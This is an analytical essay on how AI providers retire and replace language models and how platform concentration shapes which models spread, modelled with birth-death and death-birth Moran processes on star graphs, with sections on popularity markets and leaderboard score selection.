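OpenAI scheduled one large group of models for shutdown on 23 October 2026 and another for 11 December. The community-run list *OpenAI API models* on endoflife.date gives release and shutdown dates for 14 general-purpose language models in the two groups.

| Model | Released | Shutdown | Lifetime in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 44 |
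| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 36 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 23 |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 21 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| o1-pro | 19 March 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 18 |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 18 |
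| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5 pro | 6 October 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 14 |

The median is about 19 months. For o3-pro and GPT-5 pro, the release dates come from OpenAI's version names and are about two months later than those on endoflife.date.

Newer models seem to have shorter lives. It is fairer to check this by comparing models released at about the same time, because in any group retired together, the newer models will have had shorter lives. The five language models from 2023 listed on endoflife.date lasted 36 to 44 months. The five from April 2025 will have lasted 18 to 21 months when the last of them are retired in January 2027.

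Even this comparison probably overstates the change, because some of the older names covered several versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as ending in September 2024, after only 15 months.

Providers retire specialised variants sooner than main models. OpenAI scheduled nine chat and Codex variants for shutdown on 23 July and 10 August 2026. Their median lifespan was about eight months, and GPT-5.3 Chat's was just over five. Some of Anthropic's main models have also had fairly short lifespans. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14, counting from the dates in their names.

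These lifetimes show how long a model was available, which is usually the longest it could have held a slot. Many applications will have dropped GPT-4 years before October 2026. A few may keep using a model after its shutdown date, because OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for this.

The October shutdown appears to have gone ahead. OpenAI's November list of upcoming retirements no longer includes the models, and endoflife.date lists them as ended, though the site may have used the announced date.

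OpenAI's lists contain inconsistencies. Its October group included an early version of GPT-4 Turbo that had already stopped working in March, as a developer pointed out in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. In August, OpenAI listed a speech model as shut down on 23 July, but in November it listed the same model as due for removal in January 2027.

### Many models, one successor

OpenAI recommends a replacement for nearly every model it withdraws. The main list of withdrawals for 23 October had 12 entries, and by August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for seven of them, including GPT-4, the original GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. For 11 December, it recommends GPT-6.1 Sol for four of the six entries.

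If seven variants shared a set of slots equally and every developer followed OpenAI's advice, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for those slots would rise from 0.14 to 1. Kim found that most developers who named a new model stayed with the same provider, but that doesn't show whether they chose the model the provider recommended.

The recommended replacement can also change before the old model is retired. The June edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.5 for six of the seven October retirements and GPT-5.5 Pro for the other. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and replaced both as the recommendation. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, more than three months after OpenAI announced the December retirements. A developer who moved off GPT-5 in June therefore couldn't have switched to the model OpenAI now recommends.

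Some replacement models are due to be retired soon after the models they replace. OpenAI advises users of one speech-to-text model to move to a newer version before 20 January 2027, but it plans to shut down the newer version 37 days later.

Anthropic sometimes changes its recommended replacement after retiring a model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Before the retirement, the automation company Make told its customers to use Sonnet 4.6 (*Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*). Anthropic's current list is therefore a poor record of which model replaced another at the time.

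Some retired models have no successor. OpenAI scheduled its video generator Sora 2 and the API that served it for shutdown on 24 September 2026, and recommended no replacement for either. Developers whose applications used Sora 2 had to find another supplier or drop the feature, and dropping the feature also removed the slot.

### Upgrades without a choice

After a retirement notice, the developer normally has to change the model's name in the software. Some providers make the switch themselves.

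On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o, from May and August 2024, on its Standard service, which runs models within a single region. It automatically upgraded the affected deployments to GPT-5.1. The Standard service hadn't offered GPT-5.1 before, and the upgrade added it in all eight regions that had offered the old versions, seven in the United States and one in Sweden.

Microsoft put GPT-5.1 into many slots at once, as GitHub did with Copilot's base model, but Microsoft did so in places where nobody could have chosen GPT-5.1 beforehand. Customers can usually test a replacement on Microsoft's global service for about 90 days before a retirement, so the new model need not have surprised them.

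Customers had some control over the timing. Microsoft offers three settings for each deployment:

- Upgrade when Microsoft adopts a new default version.
- Upgrade only when the current version retires.
- Never upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working at retirement.

The third setting leaves an empty slot, which can't happen in a Moran process. Deployments with reserved capacity never upgrade automatically, so their owners have to move them. According to an answer on the support site Microsoft Learn, these deployments and those on the global service have until 1 October 2026.

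OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Less than three weeks later, GPT-5.1 gained slots at Microsoft.

Google has used a similar method for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash. From 3 December 2026, requests for that model go to version 1.2 and are charged at version 1.2's prices, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The old name still works, but it no longer identifies the model that is running.

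### Fine-tuned models

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model depends on the provider to keep the fine-tuned version running. OpenAI now retires fine-tuned models along with their base model. The October retirements included fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.

OpenAI used to be more lenient. When it shut down the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, it let customers keep the models they had made from it. Those models could remain available for about two years after their base was shut down.

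Retiring one base model can remove many variants. If 100 companies have each fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano for their own work, they run 100 variants. OpenAI recommends the same replacement base model to all of them, and any company that wants its specialised behaviour back has to recreate it.

OpenAI plans to stop accepting new jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform on 6 January 2027. Customers with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will lose them on 14 January. As of May 2026, Microsoft planned to keep running its customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, nine months longer than OpenAI.

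Several developers objected on OpenAI's forum. One said many people had spent a disproportionate amount of time adjusting their models. Another threatened to try Mistral, Chinese or open models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. If many developers did that, retirement would strengthen the edges from competing suppliers, but a few angry posts aren't enough to tell how many would.

### GPT-4o's two exits from ChatGPT

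OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. So many paying customers complained that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Many had become attached to a style that OpenAI had called overly flattering. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and liked GPT-4o's warmth.

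On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time giving users 15 days' notice. The Hans India's *OpenAI to Phase Out GPT-4o and Older Models from ChatGPT* (2026) notes that Sam Altman had promised to warn users before any permanent decision about older models.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The percentage is a weak measure of how many users preferred GPT-4o, because GPT-5.2 was the default and they had to select GPT-4o themselves.

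GPT-4o's versions are leaving in stages:

- 13 February 2026: GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT for most users.
- 17 February 2026: the version tuned for ChatGPT leaves OpenAI's API.
- 31 March 2026: two versions leave Microsoft's Standard service.
- 3 April 2026: business and education customers lose GPT-4o in their custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks.
- 23 October 2026: the original version leaves OpenAI's API.
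- 14 January 2027: the last two main versions are due to leave OpenAI's API.

A study that recorded one date for GPT-4o's retirement could be wrong by almost a year for some of its slots.

GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT in August 2025 also had no counterpart in a replacement graph. OpenAI still had the model and restored it after customers complained, so it didn't have to spread back from another slot. Some of its character may also survive in newer models, because OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o shaped them. Mint's *End of the road for GPT-4o and GPT-5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are meant to reproduce its warmer personality.

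### Keeping retired models

By early December 2026, Anthropic had retired 20 model versions from its API. It acknowledges that retirements force users to move to models they may like less, and that researchers lose access to models they want to study or compare. It also sees risks to safety and to the welfare of the models.

In response, Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term. It also hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but as of December 2026 it had set no date. It also interviews each model before retiring it, according to *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, a blog post by a developer, Hong.

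Storing a retired model's weights lets Anthropic bring the model back later, but it doesn't slow replacement, because a stored model holds no slots. An outside researcher who wants to repeat an experiment on Claude Opus 3 can do little with stored weights until Anthropic lets people run them.

### Open models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open model, on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. OpenAI is due to remove GPT-5 from the API on 11 December 2026. Even if OpenAI stopped offering gpt-oss-120b, anyone who had downloaded it could keep running it.

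The owner of an open model can delete its page on Hugging Face, but that only stops new downloads from that page. Other people may already have uploaded copies elsewhere, as they have with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Deleting a model can still break software. A program that downloads the model each time it starts on a new machine would fail, much as it would if it requested a retired closed model, but a program with its own copy would keep working.

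Companies that host models also retire them. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, removes the model from its control panel a week after the email, and then returns an error to every request for it. If the model is open, customers can look for another host or run the files on their own machines, which they can't do with a closed model like GPT-4.

Open models mostly decline by falling out of use. Interest in a new model usually fades within weeks, but software may keep downloading an old one, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for years. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that developers seldom remove models from their projects.

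Nobody appears to have measured how long people keep using open models after the owners abandon or delete them. Download counts can't show this, because when a model's downloads fall to zero, its users may have switched to something else or may already have the file.

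## Does replacement follow birth-death or death-birth logic?

When a provider retires a model, the slots running it need a replacement even if nothing better exists, which resembles death-birth updating. When a better model comes out, it can also take over a slot whose current model still works, which resembles birth-death updating. On a star of 100 slots, a variant with a 10% advantage is about 15 times as likely to end up in every slot under birth-death updating as under death-birth updating.

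AI models replace one another in both ways. Often, though, the vendor picks the new model itself, and then neither rule fits.

### Azure's three upgrade settings

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, lets many customers choose the order. Suppose a hospital runs version 1 of a model there, and Microsoft makes version 2 the default.

If the hospital has chosen to upgrade when a new default appears, version 2 replaces version 1 while version 1 still works, so the new version arrives first, as in birth-death updating. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before it changes a default, and the hospital can switch back until Microsoft retires version 1.

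If the hospital has chosen to upgrade only at expiry, it keeps version 1 until the retirement date and then gets a newer version. The vacancy comes first, as in death-birth updating, though Microsoft fills it immediately.

If the hospital has turned automatic upgrades off, its deployment returns errors from the retirement date, which is a death without a replacement. If the hospital installs another model by hand a week later, the vacancy came before the replacement, and several models could compete to fill it.

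A customer who ignores these options probably gets the arrival-first setting. A Microsoft employee, answering a question on Microsoft's support site (Gusain, 2024, *Version update*), said the standard choice is to upgrade when there is a new default version.

The order can also differ between slots in one company. Nagvekar (2026), in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, advises customers to upgrade high-risk or regulated applications by hand, important ones when their current model version expires, and low-risk ones as soon as the default changes. If customers follow this advice, a new default spreads first through the low-risk slots.

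Some customers have no choice about replacing a model. When Microsoft withdraws a preview model, it moves every deployment to a replacement or shuts the deployment down, with at least 30 days' notice. Its government clouds typically support only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one is introduced.

### Who picks the new model?

Under both rules, variants also compete by fitness, either to be copied or to fill a vacancy. An automatic upgrade involves neither kind of competition. Suppose the hospital's GPT-4o retires, while one nearby clinic runs a Claude model and another runs a Llama model. Under death-birth updating, Claude and Llama would compete for the hospital's slot. On Azure, neither can enter it, because Microsoft has already named a newer GPT model as the successor. The same happens with other companies' models, such as Microsoft's example of two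 older versions of Meta's Llama 70B that both retired in favour of Llama 3.3 70B.

The successor may well be popular with other customers, and Microsoft may have chosen it for that reason. But if so, the competition took place inside Microsoft, before the hospital's slot changed.

An outer slot on a star is in a similar position under death-birth updating, because only the centre can fill it. But the centre of a star also falls vacant sometimes, and the variants in the outer slots then compete to fill it. When Microsoft changes a default, the variants its Azure customers run don't compete to replace it. Because this network has no edges back to the centre, a randomly placed newcomer takes over with probability 1/N whether birth or death comes first. The hospital's setting therefore affects when its model changes much more than which model it gets.

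### Voluntary switches

Competition returns when customers choose models for themselves. Microsoft's guidance on managing models gives the example of a customer who moves from GPT-4 to DeepSeek, perhaps for a better balance of price and performance.

A voluntary switch can follow either birth-death or death-birth order. If a customer switches because DeepSeek has just released something impressive, the arrival comes first, as in birth-death updating. If the customer instead reviews its choice of model every January, it starts with the slot and then compares the available models, which is the death-birth order even though nobody has retired anything. The match isn't exact, because the current model can win the review, whereas in death-birth updating a variant that has just died can't normally refill its own slot.

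Customers also drop models that perform badly, so fitness affects which variant dies. Both standard rules apply fitness only to births. In *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) count up to eight versions of the process when fitness can also affect deaths.

Vendors can influence voluntary switches too. Microsoft's *Upgrade or switch models with Ask AI (preview)* describes a chat assistant that finds outdated models, compares alternatives and upgrades the customer's deployment. If most customers accepted its suggestions, their voluntary switches would look much like automatic upgrades.

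| What happens | Which event comes first | Who picks the new model | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade at a new default | Arrival | Microsoft | Birth-death in order only |
| Upgrade at expiry | Vacancy | Microsoft | Death-birth in order only |
| Upgrades off, slot abandoned | Vacancy | Nobody | Neither |
| Upgrades off, customer installs another model | Vacancy | Customer | Death-birth |
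| Customer switches to a new release | Arrival | Customer | Birth-death |
| Customer reviews the slot on a schedule | Review of the slot | Customer | Death-birth, except that the old model can win |
| Forced upgrade of a preview model | Usually vacancy | Microsoft | Neither |

### The star under both rules

On a large star under birth-death updating, a newcomer that starts in a random slot has a fixation probability of about

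**(1 − r⁻²) / (1 − r⁻²ᴺ).**

This is the well-mixed formula with r² in place of r. A 10% advantage therefore works like a 21% advantage in a well-mixed population. With N = 100 and r = 1.1, the formula gives about 0.174, and an exact calculation gives 0.170.

Under death-birth updating, nearly everything depends on where the newcomer starts. From the centre of a large star, its chance is about r/(1 + r), or 0.52. From one particular outer slot, it is about r²/[(1 + r)N], or 0.006. A randomly placed newcomer starts in the centre one time in N and almost always starts outside it, so its overall chance is about

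**(1/N) × r/(1 + r) + r²/[(1 + r)N] = r/N,**

which is 0.011.

The next table gives the exact values for 100 slots and r = 1.1. In a well-mixed population of this size, the newcomer's chance is about 0.09 under either rule.

| Rule | Starts in the centre | Starts in an outer slot | Starts in a random slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 0.002 | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| Death-birth | 0.523 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

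A worse variant's chance of taking over also depends heavily on the rule. Under birth-death updating, a randomly placed variant with a 10% disadvantage has about two chances in ten billion of taking over the star, compared with three in a million in a well-mixed population. Under death-birth updating, its chance is 9 in 1,000, only slightly below the 11 in 1,000 for a variant with a 10% advantage.

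### Why the order matters

Under birth-death updating on a star of 100 slots, about 99 steps in 100 copy a variant from an outer slot into the centre, so the centre changes constantly. Only about one step in 100 copies a variant outwards, and that variant is whichever one holds the centre at that moment. Higher fitness makes a variant more likely to hold the centre, and more likely to be copied outwards while it is there. Because fitness has both effects, r² appears in the formula.

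Under death-birth updating, fitness matters only when the centre falls vacant, because the centre's variant fills every vacancy in the outer slots. Each outer slot is as likely to fall vacant before the centre as after, so the centre's variant has filled half the outer slots, on average, by the time the centre falls vacant. A newcomer that starts in the centre therefore has a roughly even chance of taking over. A newcomer that starts outside has a 50% chance of disappearing before its fitness has made any difference, and if it survives, it is one of 99 competitors for the centre.

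De Souza and Neves (2020) make the same point in *Exact fixation probabilities for the Birth-Death and Death-Birth frequency-dependent Moran processes*. The outer slots drive the centre under birth-death updating, while the centre drives the outer slots under death-birth updating. They calculated fixation probabilities for a star with 20 outer slots and r = 1.2. When the new variant held a given number of outer slots, also holding the centre made almost no visible difference under birth-death updating but a clear difference under death-birth updating.

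The value of 0.170 therefore requires a centre that takes on its users' variants at almost every step. But Copilot's base model stays in place for months, and GitHub chooses the next one.

Vacancies also limit how much other layouts can favor a fitter variant. *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* proves that if every replacement starts with a vacancy, a randomly placed newcomer with an advantage has a fixation probability of at most r/(r + 1) on any graph. For r = 1.1 the limit is 0.52, so even a complete and very large funnel couldn't make such a model almost certain to take over.

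### A few vacancies are enough

Real channels probably mix the two orders. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a process in which each step follows the death-birth rule with a fixed probability and the birth-death rule otherwise.

On the star of 100 slots, if one step in ten starts with a vacancy, the chance that a variant with r = 1.1 takes over falls from 17% to just under 9%, slightly below the well-mixed value. If half the steps start with a vacancy, the chance falls to just under 5%. A weighted average of the results for the two pure rules would give about 15% and 9%, so averaging isn't a safe way to estimate the chance in a mixed channel.

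The fall is steep because copies rarely leave the centre unless an outer slot is vacant. Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps start with a vacancy. About 99 of those vacancies are in outer slots, and the centre's variant fills them. Only about nine of the other 900 steps copy the centre's variant outwards. Vacancies thus account for more than 90% of the replacements in outer slots, although they start only 10% of the steps.

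Smaller stars keep their advantage over a well-mixed population when a larger share of steps start with a vacancy. *Limits on amplifiers* gives fixation probabilities for a newcomer with r = 2 on a star of ten slots. When 20% of steps start with a vacancy, the probability is just over 0.494, slightly above the 0.491 for a well-mixed population. When half do, it is under 0.37, clearly below the well-mixed figure of 0.47.

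### Dew and Overton's death rate

Dew and Overton explain the mixture by separating births from deaths. In their model, each variant copies itself at a rate equal to its fitness, which is 1 for the established variant. Every individual also dies at an intrinsic rate, δ, whether or not anything is ready to replace it. If a copy arrives in an occupied slot, it competes with the occupant and one of them dies. If a slot becomes vacant, its neighbours compete by fitness to fill it. With δ = 0 the model follows the birth-death rule, and as δ grows it approaches the death-birth rule.

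They found that a large star suppresses selection for a fitter newcomer once δ is well above 1/√N. Since 1/√N is 0.1 for 100 slots and 0.01 for 10,000, a larger star becomes a suppressor at a lower death rate. In stars of 4, 10, 25 and 50 slots, with a newcomer of fitness 3, the change from amplifier to suppressor came before δ reached 1/√N.

For large stars above the threshold, the star's fixation probability minus the well-mixed one is

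−4δ(r − 1) / [r(r + 4δ)].

The well-mixed probability in a large population is (r − 1)/r. Adding it to the difference gives the star's own fixation probability:

**(r − 1) / (r + 4δ).**

For r = 1.1 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.1/1.5, or 0.067. For δ = 1, it is 0.1/5.1, or 0.020. The well-mixed value is 0.091, so the newcomer's chance is about a quarter lower at the lower death rate and nearly four-fifths lower at the higher one.

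These values are for very large stars. With 100 slots, δ = 0.1 is exactly at the threshold, where the approximation is least reliable. Dew and Overton's full formula for 100 slots gives about 0.069 and 0.024, which are close enough that the conclusion doesn't change.

### What δ measures

A δ of 0.1 means that an individual dies of intrinsic causes a tenth as often as an established variant produces a copy, not that retirements cause 10% of replacements.

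Many of those copies have no effect. In Dew and Overton's star, an outer slot's copy lands back in the same slot half the time, and a copy that reaches the centre displaces the occupant only half the time. An outer slot running the established variant therefore takes over the centre at a rate of 0.25. With δ = 0.1, the outer slot falls vacant at a rate of 0.1, so vacancies make up 0.1/0.35, or nearly 30%, of these two kinds of event.

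An estimate of δ for AI slots would need two rates for the same set of slots:

- how often a slot loses its model for reasons other than a rival's arrival
- how often the established model in one slot gets copied into another

Retirement schedules give a rough idea of the first rate. Microsoft normally retires a finished model 18 months after launch. A customer that adopts each model at launch and waits for it to expire has a vacancy every 18 months, or about 0.67 a year. For δ to be as low as 0.1, that customer's slot would have to send out about 6.7 copies a year to other slots. This seems unlikely for a hospital's private deployment, which other organisations may not know about. If most slots are like that, δ is well above 0.1, but we would need data on copying to establish this.

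The reason for a switch is also hard to observe. If a developer replaces GPT-4o two months before its retirement date, the notice may have forced the change, or the developer may have preferred the new model anyway. A useful record would include the date of the notice, the old and new models, the alternatives considered and the reason for the choice. Researchers could also compare slots that run closed models with similar slots whose owners run open models on their own machines. No provider can retire those copies, so any extra switching among the closed models would suggest how much retirement contributes.

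Even good records might not yield a single δ. In Dew and Overton's model, deaths occur independently across slots, while a retirement removes one variant from every slot on the same service at once. When OpenAI shut down GPT-4 in October 2026, all the applications still calling it lost access at the same time. Brewster and colleagues note that the death rate's share of events can change over time. They say that estimating the mix of birth-death and death-birth events from a real population is speculative, because it would require measured fixation probabilities or times on a known network, and different mixes might still fit the same data.

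### Which rule fits which channel?

Automatic upgrades on Azure and changes to Copilot's base model most resemble a one-way broadcast. The vendor chooses the new model, so the fixation probabilities for a star graph don't apply under either birth-death or death-birth updating.

Closed models that developers call by name fit death-birth updating better. A model's retirement creates a vacancy, and the developer decides how to fill it. But Kim found that developers seldom change provider, so competition for the vacancy is often weak. When only one provider is likely to supply the replacement, differences in fitness have little effect on which model is chosen.

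For open models that people run on their own machines, birth-death updating is the better starting point. The file keeps working, so a new model usually has to displace one that is still usable. Scheduled reviews would be an exception. But Banyongrakkul and colleagues found far more additions than migrations in software projects. This means many new open models enter slots that no model held before, a case neither rule covers.

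Routers fall between these cases. OpenRouter's Auto Router chooses among many models at the start of a conversation, so each new conversation resembles a vacancy. But it chooses by price and predicted performance, and the model doesn't have to come from a neighbouring slot. Later in the conversation, a new model has to offer enough improvement to justify the cost of switching, which is closer to the birth-death order. When a model fails, the vacancy comes first, but the router fills it with the next model on a list the customer has already set.

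## Does platform concentration amplify or dampen selection?

Platform concentration can amplify or dampen selection. A dominant platform resembles the centre of a star graph, and a star amplifies selection under birth-death updating but suppresses it under death-birth updating. The table gives the fixation probability of a newcomer that starts in one of 100 slots, chosen at random.

| Structure | 10% advantage (r = 1.1) | 10% disadvantage (r = 0.9) | First figure divided by second |
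|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, either rule | 0.09 | 0.000003 | about 30,000 |
| Star, birth-death | 0.170 | 0.0000000002 | about 700 million |
| Star, death-birth | 0.011 | 0.009 | 1.2 |
| One-way broadcast | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |

Weak selection makes good new variants less likely to take over and bad ones more likely to. A variant with a 10% disadvantage is roughly 3,000 times as likely to take over the star graph under death-birth updating as it is to take over a well-mixed population.

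This matters most if good newcomers are rare. Suppose nine newcomers in ten have r = 0.9 and the tenth has r = 1.1. In a well-mixed population, worse variants would account for about one takeover in 3,000. On the death-birth star, they would account for 88%, almost the same as their 90% share of newcomers.

### A centre with competition

A dominant centre can also strengthen selection under death-birth updating, if the outer slots can replace one another. Allen and colleagues studied one such layout, the fan, in which the outer slots form small groups. Each outer slot links strongly to the others in its group and weakly to the centre.

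With groups of two, the partner's variant competes with the centre's to fill a vacant outer slot, so fitness matters there too. For a fan of 50 pairs linked extremely weakly to a centre, their formula gives a variant with r = 1.1 a fixation probability of 0.123, compared with 0.090 in a well-mixed population of the same size. For a variant with r = 0.9, the probability is about three in 100 million, compared with three in a million in the well-mixed population.

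On large fans the benefit disappears once r exceeds about 1.6, and the weak links make a takeover very slow. Still, the fan has a single centre, like the star. A platform whose customers also copy models from one another could therefore have a very different effect from one whose customers get models only from the platform.

### Starting at the centre or the edge

The table's figures are for newcomers that appear in random slots, but companies can often choose where to start. A phone maker can start at the centre by installing its own assistant as the default, while a hobbyist who shares a fine-tuned model starts at the edge.

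*Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* gives formulas for the chance that a variant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over. Under death-birth updating, this chance is the number of links at the variant's starting slot divided by the sum of the link counts of all slots. The centre of a 100-slot star has 99 links and each outer slot has one, so a variant has a chance of 1/2 if it starts in the centre and 1/198 if it starts in an outer slot. Under birth-death updating, the chance is inversely proportional to the starting slot's number of links, which makes it about 1/99 from an outer slot and 1/9,802 from the centre.

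Under death-birth updating, a 10% difference in fitness does little to offset the advantage of starting in the centre. A variant with fitness r = 0.9 that starts in the centre takes over with probability 0.47, which is about 80 times the probability for a variant with r = 1.1 that starts in an outer slot (0.006).

The same study proves that no starting slot improves a neutral variant's odds under both rules. The product of its chances under the two rules is never more than 1/N². For every slot on the 100-slot star, the product is about 0.00005, half the maximum.

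Some networks amplify selection under both birth-death and death-birth updating. The researchers built one by loosely connecting a part that amplifies under the first rule to a part that amplifies under the second. With 1,001 slots and r = 1.05, it raised the fixation probability by 44% under birth-death updating and 14% under death-birth updating. Nothing suggests that AI distribution has this carefully balanced layout.

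### One centre or ten

At r = 1.1, a star of 100 slots loses its advantage if even one step in ten starts with a vacancy. *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* compares the star with a network in which ten centres each link to all 90 outer slots, with no other links. The star tends to amplify selection more when vacancies are rare, but the ten-centre network keeps amplifying selection for slightly fitter variants until almost half the steps start with a vacancy.

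The likely reason is that ten variants can compete for each vacant outer slot. A market with ten platforms might therefore preserve selection better than a market with one, but only if customers could switch to any of the ten and each platform adopted variants from any customer. A company that can get models only from its existing supplier still occupies an outer slot in a star graph.

### The platform as chooser

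So far we have assumed that vacancies at the centre are filled in proportion to fitness, so a variant with a 10% fitness advantage is only 10% more likely to be copied there than an equally common rival. A platform that tests models before choosing one could favour the better model much more strongly.

Let R be the newcomer's advantage in the platform's choice. If R is 10, the platform is ten times as likely to copy from a slot that runs the newcomer as from one that runs the established variant. On the death-birth star, fitness matters only when the centre falls vacant, so R simply replaces r. A newcomer that starts in one outer slot then takes over with probability

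**[R / (N + 2R − 2)] × [((N − 1)R + 1) / ((N − 1)(R + 1))].**

The first part is the chance that the newcomer reaches the centre before its own slot falls vacant. The second is its chance of taking over from there. For 100 slots:

| R | Chance that the platform picks the newcomer from its one slot | Chance that the newcomer takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1% | 0.006 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.013 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.077 |
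| 100 | 51% | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.48 |

When R is far below N, the newcomer's chance is on the order of R/N. When R is far above N, the chance approaches one half but can't exceed it, because the newcomer's slot is as likely to fall vacant before the centre as after it. A newcomer that already held ten outer slots would have a chance of 10/11, since it would fail only if all ten fell vacant before the centre did.

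When R is about 12, an edge variant has the same chance as a variant with a 10% advantage in a well-mixed population, so a platform that selects strongly enough can outweigh the effect of the graph's shape.

But R can be high even if the platform doesn't judge variants well. Suppose it lists each variant once and picks between them by coin toss. The newcomer runs in only one of the 99 outer slots, but it has a 50% chance of being picked, regardless of its quality. That is equivalent to an R of 98 at that first vacancy.

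The outcome depends on how often the platform picks the better variant. The next table assumes it does so with a fixed probability whenever the centre falls vacant and both variants are available. The newcomer again starts in one of the 99 outer slots.

| How often the platform picks the better variant | Chance that a better newcomer takes over | Chance that a worse newcomer takes over |
|---|---|---|
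| 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.002 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

A platform that correctly identifies the better variant 90% of the time gives a better newcomer about five times the chance of taking over that a 10% advantage would give it in a well-mixed population. It also gives a worse newcomer several hundred times the chance that a 10% disadvantage would give it there. The platform isn't an amplifier in the strict sense, because it raises both chances. "Better" means better by the platform's own criteria, so a router that selects mostly on price would treat the cheaper model as better.

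### Choosing by popularity

Platforms often show people what others have chosen. Hugging Face displays download counts, and OpenRouter ranks models by use. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how such information affects a market for songs.

Researchers built a website where 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A random fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight separate "worlds", where visitors could also see how many people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

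The researchers ran this experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. They were even more unequal when the most popular songs were listed first.

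Success was also harder to predict. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. If a song had 6% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference was four percentage points. The average difference was larger than between random halves of the independent group, and even larger in the second experiment.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. A popularity ranking might therefore be good at excluding the worst models but poor at finding the best one.

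The difference between the two experiments is less certain, because the visitors changed as well as the layout. The first group was 36% female and the second 74%, although the researchers doubted that this had much effect. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports similar results from a third experiment with 2,930 people, nearly all adults. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), distorted popularity information weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

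A hospital choosing a model can test candidates on its own records and measure their errors, so it has less need to follow the crowd than a person choosing a song. But it can't test the millions of models on Hugging Face. Salganik and Watts, whose experiment offered only 48 songs, suggest that people take popularity as a sign of quality when there are too many products to consider.

### Choosing from a leaderboard

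A platform could instead rely on a leaderboard that compares the models directly. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote on which is better. Arena turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2 million of these contests between 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

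A model's score depends partly on which questions and voters it happens to get, so a company that publishes the highest of several scores will tend to publish a lucky one. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

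The site's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly notes that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. The important question is how much it gains and for how long.

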